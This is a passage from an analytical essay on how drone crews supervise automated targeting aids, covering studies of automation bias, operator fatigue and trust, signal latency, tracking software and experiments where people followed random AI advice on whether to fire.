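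Crews may become busier, because the US Army wants one operator to control several drones at once. According to Aerospace America, operators who tried a similar arrangement in NASA simulations said they would not be able to monitor several aircraft at once and would have to rely more on automation for routine work. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines how the work becomes more complex when several operators have to coordinate several aircraft. Delivery companies already have pilots who each manage several drones, but those pilots don't have to judge who is on the ground.

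### How false alarms and misses change where people look

Crews react differently to an automated aid's false alarms and its misses. False alarms should mainly reduce an operator's compliance, meaning her readiness to act on an alert, while misses should mainly reduce her reliance, meaning her readiness to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. Changing the alert threshold changes how often each error occurs, so it also changes how the operator behaves.

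Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this model in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems, with an aid that warned them of faults. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the faults, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

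*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment with 39 student pilots that used eye tracking to study where their attention went. Each pilot flew a drone to a series of targets, inspected them with a camera and looked for small camouflaged objects along the way. They also had to notice when a gauge showed that one of the drone's systems had failed, which happened ten times.

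One group had no alert for these failures, and another had an alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right 60% of the time, and the researchers told each of these groups which kind of error its alert tended to make. One alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. In the table, "busy" means the pilot was inspecting something on the ground when the failure occurred.

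| | No alert | Alert always right | Alert prone to false alarms | Alert prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the camera view | 50% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Share of time looking at the gauges | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with the perfect alert spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with no alert, and more time on the camera view. This is the clearest evidence from drone work that a reliable aid moves attention elsewhere. It isn't evidence of complacency, because the researchers had correctly told these pilots that the alert was perfect, so they lost nothing by looking away. To find out whether the pilots had stopped checking the gauges altogether, the researchers would have had to make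 the alert fail once without warning.

By contrast, pilots whose alert missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alert. They found 61% of the camouflaged objects in the camera view, against 89% for pilots without an alert, although the difference was not statistically significant. A crew that distrusts an engine alarm could therefore overlook a person on the ground.

False alarms made busy pilots slow to respond. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, about as long as pilots without an alert took to find a failure. They then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alert group confirming that the failure was real. They also looked at the gauges nearly as often as the group with no alert, so the alert didn't save them much monitoring. Wickens and colleagues suspect that false alarms had created a general distrust of the system, so the two kinds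 of mistake don't have entirely separate effects.

The extra seconds could be valuable with a target detector. A crew that expects some of the boxes to be wrong may study each one before reporting a target, as sceptics want. But it may also be slow to look at a box around men preparing an ambush. The comparison has limits. Engine gauges are easier to read than people, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that such aids stop being useful below about 70% accuracy. A military would be unlikely to keep a detector that was right only 60% of the time. With a much better detector, a crew might behave more like the pilots whose alert never failed.

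### Tired operators do not always trust more

Tired crews on long shifts may accept whatever the software proposes. An experiment at the University of Central Florida created conditions that favoured this. For two hours, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones in a session that researchers had designed to be undemanding. In one task, software marked some of the several tanks in a still image as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. Checking it properly took some care because friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their dimensions and the length of the gun barrel.

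The software was right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest. As expected, the students got bored, and they reported feeling far less engaged at the end than at the start. With the poorer software, their accuracy on the strike task held steady for about 45 minutes and declined over the next hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see from the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes. With the better software, the decline was shorter and milder. After the first 45 minutes, students in both groups let more images expire unopened.

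On the strike task, the students agreed with the software less as time passed, especially when it was often wrong. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue led people to approve prompts automatically. The students went from accepting more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified to accepting too few. The researchers suggest that tired students ignored the advice because judging it was extra work.

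This counts against the sceptics' view, but it doesn't settle the matter. The experiment measured how often students agreed with the software, so it can't distinguish those who studied the tanks before agreeing from those who clicked without checking. Even the better software was wrong about once in every seven or eight images, or roughly eight times a session, so the students were regularly reminded that it could fail.

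For the US Army study *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Wilson, Long and colleagues recruited 22 soldiers qualified on the Army's Shadow or Gray Eagle drones. Most had been on duty for more than twelve hours when the session began. They spent an hour in the Army's simulator, searching for an important target in a busy civilian area. A new aid also alerted them to armoured personnel carriers, and they had to verify each alert before it disappeared. The aid was 90% accurate for eleven operators and 70% accurate for the other eleven, and all its mistakes were false alarms.

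Wilson and colleagues wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust in later research. They expected the difference in accuracy to have a large effect, but scores on two standard trust questionnaires were almost the same in both groups. Operators with the more accurate aid did agree more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves.

The aid's accuracy affected trust more when operators were tired. Among the least tired operators, those with the better aid scored 0.41 points higher on trust than those with the poorer one. Among the most tired, the gap was 5.02 points. Tired operators trusted the better aid more than fresher operators did, and trusted the poorer one less. Wilson and colleagues see a parallel with the Florida students, who grew more sensitive to the software's reliability as they tired.

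If tired operators trust an aid most when it is accurate, as Wilson and colleagues' results suggest, then a good detector on a long shift is the combination that worries sceptics. The finding is fragile, though, because dividing 22 people between two aids and three levels of fatigue leaves an average of fewer than four per group. It is also based on what operators said about their trust. The researchers don't report whether either group checked fewer alerts, so an operator who reported great trust may still have checked every one.

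### Leaving more of the attack to software

A lapse in checking should be more dangerous under management by exception, because the attack goes ahead unless the crew stops it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested this arrangement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve people, most of them Air Force officers or officer cadets, each directed four simulated drones against a list of targets in two half-hour sessions, one with far more changes of plan than the other.

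Each person used one of four versions of the software. The most basic showed the schedule as a table, and another showed it as a coloured timeline. A third added advice on how to avoid busy periods. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to stop it.

Management by exception produced the least delay and, in the busier session, better scores than the version that gave advice. Its users also seemed to understand the current situation best, although Mitchell and colleagues had expected them to become bored and complacent. But they answered questions from headquarters slowly, and the researchers suspect these users had to work harder to keep track of a mission they were not carrying out themselves.

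The results give little support to the warning in the experiment's summary that this arrangement also led to more mistaken attacks on friendly targets. These were attacks on targets that a message had removed from the orders during the mission. Participants made eight in all, seven of them in the busier session. The differences between the four versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), and people using the basic table also did badly. With only three people on each version, one careless participant could have produced the pattern. There is stronger evidence that people made more mistakes when plans changed often.

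Mitchell and colleagues also observed that participants who had the timeline but fired the weapons themselves often looked at little else. Many flew drones straight through threats that were visible on the map. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed that an attack was due, then found that the drone was circling the wrong target. The timeline was accurate, but it had drawn their attention away from the map they needed to check it against. A box around a truck could similarly draw a crew's attention away from the rest of the street.

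Other comparisons have found no harm from greater automation. *Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences and automation* reports no significant difference in a drone simulator between management by exception and an arrangement that required consent for each action. Williams (2012) expected automation to make people complacent but found no sign of this in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. His 32 participants, half of them pilots, supervised a simulated drone on a flight of about 40 minutes. Some entered each change of course themselves, while others watched the drone follow its route automatically. The two groups dealt equally well with the engine failures that Williams introduced.

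Williams suggests that the flight may have been too short or the task too simple. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result, since he cites earlier research in which complacency appeared within 20 minutes. A more important reason may be that the relevant number on the screen turned red at every failure. A crew gets no such warning when a truck is mislabeled, because a wrong label looks just like a correct one. The experiment therefore showed that people supervising automation can respond to a warning, which is much easier than noticing an error without one.

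Another of Williams's findings looks more like the reliance that sceptics describe. When the drone drifted off its heading, the number turned red only after the error reached ten degrees. Three of the eight pilots without an audible alarm corrected the drift before then, but none of the eight with an alarm did. Some participants had plainly noticed the drift but waited with the cursor over the correction button. They may simply have been following their instructions, which defined the failure by that ten-degree limit, but they still waited for the system to signal a problem they could see for themselves. The alarm did help participants respond to an engine failure. A quarter of those without sound took more than five seconds to respond, while nobody with sound did.

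### Refusing automation that works

Crews can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this disuse, and they call excessive reliance misuse. Wilson and colleagues give an example from the Army, where some operators of the Shadow drone reject its highly reliable automatic landing system and land the aircraft manually. Manual landing requires a long, complex checklist, which gives the operator more chances to make a mistake.

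Such operators may have reasons that accident figures don't capture. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She linked this to how much people's confidence and standing at work depend on skill. Someone who sometimes does the job by hand knows they can take over if they must. An Army operator who lands a Shadow manually puts the aircraft at some risk but keeps up a skill that would fade if the automatic system did every landing.

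The same person might refuse an automatic landing but accept a target label too readily, because trust in one system need not carry over to another. Experience can also correct a mistaken view of the landing system more easily. Everyone in the control station can see whether a drone has landed safely, so an operator who distrusts the system has plenty of chances to reconsider. A crew that accepts a wrong label and destroys a truck may never learn that the label was wrong.

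## What signal delay and lost links do to a crew's judgment

The US Air Force plans eventually to stop all manual take-offs and landings of the Reaper, Munguia reports in *SLR*, an Air Force article about the change. Crews have needed a local radio link to take off or land manually because the satellite link responds too slowly, but an onboard autopilot doesn't have to wait for a signal. Delay has therefore helped turn pilots into supervisors, and it could do the same to the people who aim the cameras and the laser. A stronger claim is that a crew watching delayed video can't properly judge a target at all.

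### Where the delay comes from

A drone's camera captures a frame, an encoder compresses it, the link carries it, a computer on the ground decodes it and a monitor displays it to the crew. *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023), a survey of drone video, adds up the delays from these steps to get the age of the picture. The crew's commands are delayed too. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) traces a command to a remotely driven road vehicle, where a turn of the steering wheel becomes data, crosses the network, becomes a command and moves the wheels. A sensor operator who turns a drone's camera must wait for the command to reach the drone and for the new picture to come back. Published delay figures can differ by a factor of two because some cover one direction and others cover both.

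Distance sets a minimum delay between a crew's command and its visible result. Many military drones use geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 km. A signal travelling at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, takes roughly 0.24 seconds to go up to the satellite and down again. Sending a command and seeing its result takes two such trips, or about 0.48 seconds, as Hernández and Reviriego (2026) calculate in *A Brief Overview of Non-Terrestrial Networks (Updated 2026)*. Signals travel more slowly in glass fibre, and 10,000 km of cable would add 0.05 seconds each way.

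Reported delays are much longer than distance alone would cause. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* says data takes about a second to travel from the United States to a drone over Yemen. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way, citing a 2005 report. Two seconds is therefore a reasonable figure for a slow round trip, but distance, including the cable, explains less than 0.6 seconds of it.

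Most of the remaining delay comes from handling the data. In *AirSwarm* (2025), researchers hovered a small drone 10 metres from the computer controlling it. Commands took about 26 milliseconds to reach the drone and video took about 175 milliseconds to come back, although light crosses 10 metres in a tiny fraction of a millisecond. They attribute the video delay mainly to compression, decompression and the Wi-Fi link's limited capacity. Larger drones show a similar gap between the signal's travel time and the total delay. *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay on En Route Air Traffic* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by RTCA, an American aviation standards body, that a control link could achieve a one-way delay of 226 milliseconds over ground radio and 720 milliseconds over a geostationary satellite. Only about a third of the 720 milliseconds is travel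 to and from the satellite.

Compression also removes detail. CorpWatch says an analyst needs video at about 45 megabits per second to tell whether someone is holding an object the size of a rifle, while one Reaper sensor sent between 3 and 10. Those figures are old, and better compression has probably narrowed the gap. Lost detail may still be a bigger problem than delay when a crew is judging who is in a truck, because the crew can wait a second for a late picture but can't recover what the encoder has discarded.

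The two-second figure may soon be out of date for many drones. Satellites in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink satellites, fly at around 550 km, so the four crossings can take less than a hundredth of a second. For *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) flew a Starlink terminal on civilian drones over rural areas and found that 95% of round trips took less than 50 milliseconds. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) reports 44 milliseconds for Starlink on airliners, compared with 703 to 757 for providers that use higher orbits. These figures cover only the network, so a crew would still have to wait for video processing.

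The armed forces are also moving towards low-orbit links. FlightGlobal reports two test flights of the Gray Eagle, an armed Army drone, over a low-orbit network. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has also flown one over a low-orbit link. Its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* says that this cut latency "significantly", but gives no figure. A low-orbit link can still slow down abruptly. When Chintareddy and colleagues tilted their terminal 60 degrees towards the south in a ground test, the round trip rose above 800 milliseconds and the data almost stopped, so a drone that banks steeply might briefly lose the lower latency.

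### How delay affects flying and aiming

A US Navy drone operator, David Lampe, described the effect of signal delay after simulator tests of two older drones, the Pioneer and the Predator. "I make my input but it doesn't respond, so I input more," he says in Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*. Then all the inputs take effect, and he overcorrects in the other direction. The testers crashed the simulated aircraft hundreds of times while looking for the longest delay an operator could manage.

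People often adapt to signal delay by making a small movement, waiting to see its effect, and then making another. *Data Transmission Latency and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research which found that people switch to this "move and wait" approach when the delay exceeds about 300 milliseconds. It works well enough on a parked truck. But if centring the camera takes four corrections, each with a two-second delay, the operator spends eight seconds waiting, and a truck moving at ordinary road speed may have left a zoomed-in view by then.

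*Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems During Critical Phases* (Zingale and Taylor, 2015) reports a simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which 11 drone pilots took off and landed with little automation and delays of 180, 494, 750 or 1,026 milliseconds. Half the scenarios included crosswinds. As the delay grew, pilots strayed further from the planned path and rated the aircraft harder to handle. Performance was worse than in the baseline condition at delays above 494 milliseconds, which gives a rough idea of when delay becomes a problem.

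Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, tested a much harder task, dogfighting, in his dissertation, *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (2021). He had 29 fighter pilots fly 12 simulated dogfights each, with delays of up to 1.25 seconds between moving a control and seeing the response. He scored their position from 1, directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, to −1, directly in front. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell from 0.539 to 0.133 in fights that began at high speed and from 0.659 to 0.189 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground.

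A Reaper circling a road doesn't demand anything like this, so the scores are weak evidence of how well its crew could follow a truck. Skill also made a large difference, since one pilot averaged 0.668 at the longest delay. *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, which used brain recordings, similarly found that novice pilots of small drones soon resorted to reacting to each error, while advanced pilots kept predicting what the drone would do.

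While watching the fights, Thirtyacre noticed that as the delay grew, pilots became absorbed in correcting their own manoeuvres and only occasionally went back to observing the situation. He didn't measure this separately, but it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of how manual tasks compete for attention. A sensor operator struggling to keep a truck in view probably has less attention for the people in it.

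A crew may be a poor judge of how much the delay is affecting it. In *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings* (Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots steered a simulated drone through a series of rings towards a runway. Every measured flight had a two-second delay, so the results can't show how much the delay affected performance. But pilots' ratings of their workload during the flight were only loosely related to how accurately they flew (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the correlation was weaker for ratings on a standard questionnaire after each flight (0.26).

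These researchers all measured how well people flew, but none tested whether delay made people worse at recognising what they were looking at, the most important question before a strike.

### Whether delay weakens the sense of control

Delay might also change how responsible a person feels for the result. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing something through one's own action, and it depends partly on how soon the effect follows the action. Berberian and colleagues at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, tested whether delay weakens the sense of agency.

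In their first experiment, people used a stylus to move a cursor to a target, and the cursor responded after a delay of 0, 250, 750 or 1,500 milliseconds. They then rated how much they had controlled the movement and estimated the gap between reaching the target and hearing a tone. The estimate relies on an earlier finding that people perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily. The researchers set the real gap independently of the cursor's delay, so a longer estimate suggested a weaker sense of agency.

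As expected, ratings of control fell steadily as the delay grew, and estimates of the gap lengthened. At delays of 750 and 1,500 milliseconds, the estimates did not differ significantly from those made when the cursor moved by itself and the person only watched. Many satellite links have delays in this range.

Two further experiments used a simulated drone camera. Participants either pointed it at a fixed target or kept it on a moving one, with and without an on-screen circle that immediately showed where the camera would end up. The circle improved their performance and made them feel more in control, but it didn't make the picture any more current. It couldn't show where the target would be or whether someone had just stepped in front of it.

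These results are tentative. Berberian and colleagues report nine participants in the first experiment and ten in the tracking task, but their statistics imply 18 and 20. Moving a cursor is also very different from killing someone. A missile may take half a minute to arrive even on a fast link, and a pilot who has waited an hour for permission to fire is unlikely to forget that they pulled the trigger. Delay seems more likely to weaken a pilot's sense of steering the camera than their sense of having decided to attack, but the moral consequences would be serious if it weakened both.

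### Timing a strike on a moving truck

Suppose a Reaper crew is watching a pickup truck travel at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The video takes one second to reach the crew, and a command takes one second to reach the aircraft. They think for five seconds before firing, and the missile flies for 25 seconds.

| Stage | Time | Distance the truck travels |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the crew | 1 s | 15 m |
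| Crew deliberate | 5 s | 75 m |
| Command reaches the drone | 1 s | 15 m |
| Missile flies to the truck | 25 s | 375 m |
| Total | 32 s | 480 m |

The link accounts for 30 of the 480 metres. The missile's flight accounts for 375, which a pilot in the aircraft would also have to allow for.

The crew also keep watching while they think, and their picture is never more than about a second old. The truck moves in that second, but the facts that matter most for judging the target usually don't change. If the crew saw the men in the truck loading a mortar, that evidence still holds a second later. A crew who have watched the truck for an hour lack only the last second of evidence, so a delay of this length doesn't prevent them from judging whether the truck is a proper target.

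Signal delay shortens the time a crew has to change their minds after firing. The operator can still divert the missile by moving the laser, but the missile needs time to turn. Suppose it needs five seconds, the operator takes two to react, and the picture and the command are each delayed by one second. The operator can then save a child who runs into the road only if the child appears at least nine seconds before impact. Without the delay, seven seconds would be enough. A targeted truck moving at 15 metres per second covers 135 metres in nine seconds and 105 in seven, so the delay adds 30 metres of road on which the crew can no longer respond to anyone who appears. They can reduce the danger by looking further ahead before they fire, but only if the camera isn't zoomed in so far that the road is out of view.

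Voice delay can also hinder someone else who wants to stop the attack. Hayashi and colleagues had eight retired air traffic controllers talk to eight remote pilots in a NASA simulation, with one-way voice delays of 400, 900 or 2,000 milliseconds. At the longest delay, people talked over each other more often, which can block radio messages. Over a similarly slow radio link, a crew could miss a ground controller's first call to abort, and repeating it might use up much of the time left to divert the missile.

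A small attack drone gives its pilot less time. If the pilot recognises the vehicle four seconds before impact, a two-second delay would use up half the remaining time and make the drone almost impossible to steer by hand. In practice, the pilot is usually a few kilometres away and uses a direct radio link. With the 175-millisecond video delay from *AirSwarm*, a drone flying at 25 metres per second would travel a little over four metres, about the length of a car, before the pilot saw where it had been. The pilot's judgment suffers mainly because the attack run is short, and a faster link would hardly change that.

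### Why delay leads crews to rely on tracking software

A Reaper crew that can still judge a truck despite the delay may struggle to keep a laser on it, and the obvious solution is to let software do the tracking. In *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*, Dougherty, Hill and Moore (2002) simulated manual tracking, with an operator on the ground aiming a drone's laser at a moving vehicle for a guided weapon. The vehicle had already moved by the time the operator saw it, and it moved again while the command travelled back. The average miss therefore grew in proportion to both the delay and the vehicle's speed.

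Their fastest vehicle travelled at 50 feet per second, almost exactly the speed of the pickup truck in the example. With a two-second round-trip delay, the laser would land about 30 metres behind the truck, which is perhaps six metres long. The model assumes that the operator never aims ahead, so it overstates the error of a practised operator. But aiming ahead works only while the driver keeps a steady course, and a varying delay is harder to allow for.

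Tracking software on the drone avoids the problem by moving the camera and laser immediately, without sending anything to the ground. Thirtyacre recommends similar automation for remote fighter pilots, whose aircraft could control their own speed. Defenders of automation are probably right that tracking software should also help the crew's judgment, because an operator who no longer has to follow the truck with a joystick can study the people in it.

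When software does the tracking, the crew sees a crosshair resting on a truck and can easily take this as confirmation that it is the right truck. The steady crosshair shows only that the software has found something resembling what it was following in the previous frame. If the track jumps to a similar truck under a bridge, the crosshair will look just as steady. An operator tracking by hand would at least know that they had lost sight of the truck and had to choose between two. Delay could therefore contribute to a wrongful strike even when the picture is recent enough to judge, because it gives the crew a good reason to hand over the tracking that used to keep them aware of which truck was which.

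By Munguia's account, most Reaper crews have never launched or landed the aircraft. Crews will now supervise the autopilot during landings over a satellite link and "can intervene immediately" if something goes wrong, but their commands will still be subject to the satellite delay that made manual landing impractical. Bainbridge's irony applies here, and crews will have to cope with the delay as well as their lack of practice.

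A sensor operator who notices that the track has jumped to another truck would have to take over and aim by hand despite the signal delay, with a missile already in the air. The operator may have left the aiming to the software for months, and might reasonably hesitate to overrule a track that looks stable.

Besides delay, another reason for these changes is the smaller ground team, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* describes as the main advantage of automatic landing. An operation that once took about 55 maintainers now needs ten. Even if faster satellites make manual control easier, the Air Force may not bring it back, because it would still want to send fewer people.

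### When the link is jammed or lost

An enemy can lengthen the delay or cut the link by transmitting noise on the drone's frequencies. Dougherty and colleagues warn that a few seconds of jamming may be enough if the crew is aiming or releasing a weapon at the time. If a Reaper loses its link before launch, that should prevent the attack, because nobody can command it to fire the missile. If the link fails after launch, onboard software may keep the laser on the truck, but the crew can no longer aim it elsewhere.

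Partial jamming could mislead a crew more than a blank screen would. When a link weakens, the encoder can send less data and lose detail, or keep sending the same amount and let the delay grow. People don't always notice a growing delay. Hayashi and colleagues describe 1960s research in which Bell Telephone Laboratories secretly added delays to its staff's phone lines. Most callers didn't notice, and when a call seemed poor they tended to blame the other speaker for being slow or inattentive. Similarly, a crew might take a late picture of an empty road as proof that the road is still empty, unless the screen shows how old the picture is.

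Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their links as they near the target, because jammers protect many targets and hills or buildings can block the signal as a drone descends. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack on a marked vehicle without its pilot. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep that match in the centre of the picture.

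If the pilot places the marker 500 metres from a parked vehicle and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the last approach takes 20 seconds. That is almost as long as the missile takes in the Reaper example, but a Reaper crew with a working link can still divert the missile for most of its flight. Once the small drone's link fails, its pilot can't respond if a family walks up to the vehicle or the soldiers beside it raise their hands.

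A pilot who can't call a drone back after approving an attack has still made a decision, just as a soldier does when firing an artillery shell. But a drone, unlike a shell, can switch targets after that decision, because its guidance software goes on matching images. If the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke and locks onto a similar one, the drone will attack something the pilot never chose.

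Published figures from Ukraine suggest that terminal guidance works well but was still rare at the end of 2024. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that it raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. By her count, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance, though the share has probably grown a good deal since. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, told Reuters in October 2024 that the success rate without AI was 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots. He predicted a rate of about 80% with AI. If he is right, the software helps beginners most, and they are also the pilots least able to tell when it has marked the wrong thing.

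These rates count any drone that hits what it was aimed at as a success, even if the target was a civilian van. They measure how well the software steers in the pilot's place during the last few seconds, not whether the pilot saw the target clearly enough beforehand.

Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but radio jamming doesn't affect it. The pilot usually keeps a clear picture until impact, so a pilot who sees a child beside the target can still turn the drone away.

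## Experiments on whether people follow a system's advice to shoot

A pilot with a clear picture can still turn a drone away from the wrong target, but may have to overrule the software that marked it. Four recent studies tested how readily people overrule such advice. Participants had to tell friends from enemies, or threats from bystanders, with advice that was wrong about half the time. In one study, most people gave up their own answer when a machine's advice contradicted it. In another, the machine's labels had no measurable effect on decisions to shoot.

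These results conflict less than they seem to, because only some of the experiments let participants see whether the advice was right.

### Advice that nobody could check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people direct a simulated armed drone to 12 destinations. At each one, the screen flashed eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a tick to mark enemies, and four had a wavy line to mark civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

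After the participant had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and had said that the final decision was the participant's. The researchers had programmed it to agree with the participant half the time, whatever the right answer was. Participants never learned whether they had been correct.

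To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so no one could protect civilians just by never firing.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
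| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024), omits this qualification when it says final choices were right only about 50% of the time. In the other half of the trials, people kept nearly all their first answers, so the students' accuracy across all 12 trials probably fell by about nine percentage points rather than eighteen.

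The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of one. The second compared the projected humanoid with a talking machine that didn't look human, and with a version of that machine that gave its opinions only in a text box. The text box is the most similar of these to a label on a drone crew's screen, and people still reversed 65.1% of the answers it contradicted.

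Most participants had some reason to change their answers when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, those who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. In the second, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes an adviser is more accurate should normally switch when the two disagree. But the robot's answers were random, so the participants were mistaken to believe it was more accurate than they were.

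The disagreements did give participants one clue, because when two independent judges disagree half the time on a question with two possible answers, at least one of them is doing no better than guessing. But a participant who had seen each picture for less than a second could easily think they were the one guessing, and six disagreements are too few to support a firm conclusion.

People changed their answer from "enemy" to "ally" more readily than from "ally" to "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may therefore be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring about wrong prompts to fire, but it also means that bad advice could lead a crew to dismiss a real ambush.

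The task tested memory for a symbol, and the researchers say that it does not resemble how militaries identify targets. A sensor operator who doubts a system's label for a truck can usually look at the truck again. The experiment is more relevant when a crew can't examine the evidence, for example when software has identified the men in the truck from intercepted signals. Holbrook described the project as being about "high-risk decisions made under uncertainty when the AI is unreliable".

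### Identifying aircraft with an adviser's help

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples represented the adult population in seven of the countries and urban adults in China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by checking the shape of its wings and tail.

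Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. They then completed ten more rounds, five easier and five harder, with parts of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either had extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

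People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, whereas the 58% and 67% in the robot experiments cover only cases in which the robot disagreed. Random advice about aircraft would have matched the participant's first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes came when the adviser disagreed, people gave way in as many as 46% of disagreements.

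During practice, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so the average participant had little reason to insist on their own answer. People who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed more than 25% of their answers after advice from the AI, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. Participants also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

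Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after getting its advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. They argue that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while people who know more understand its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because half the advice was right and changing an answer was often an improvement. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Knowing about AI may have helped them judge when to follow its advice, although people who know about AI probably differ from others in many ways.

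Horowitz and Kahn later joined a West Point researcher to repeat the experiment with 236 cadets at the academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians.

The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

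The second pair of figures is about twice as high mainly because it covers only the rounds with wrong advice; the adjustments had little effect on the figures. Even these figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and had nothing to change. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' correct answers and about 35% of the civilians'.

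The cadets' advantage was large, but it rests on only 20 cases of a cadet following wrong advice. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar. Within the two groups, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being a West Point cadet seems to have mattered, but the reason could be military training, the kind of person the academy selects, or more effort than people usually put into an online survey.

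### Whether the cadets really rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets rejected good advice about as often as civilians did. They based this on classifying 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians' as algorithm aversion. The published counts don't support this conclusion, because they seem to include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

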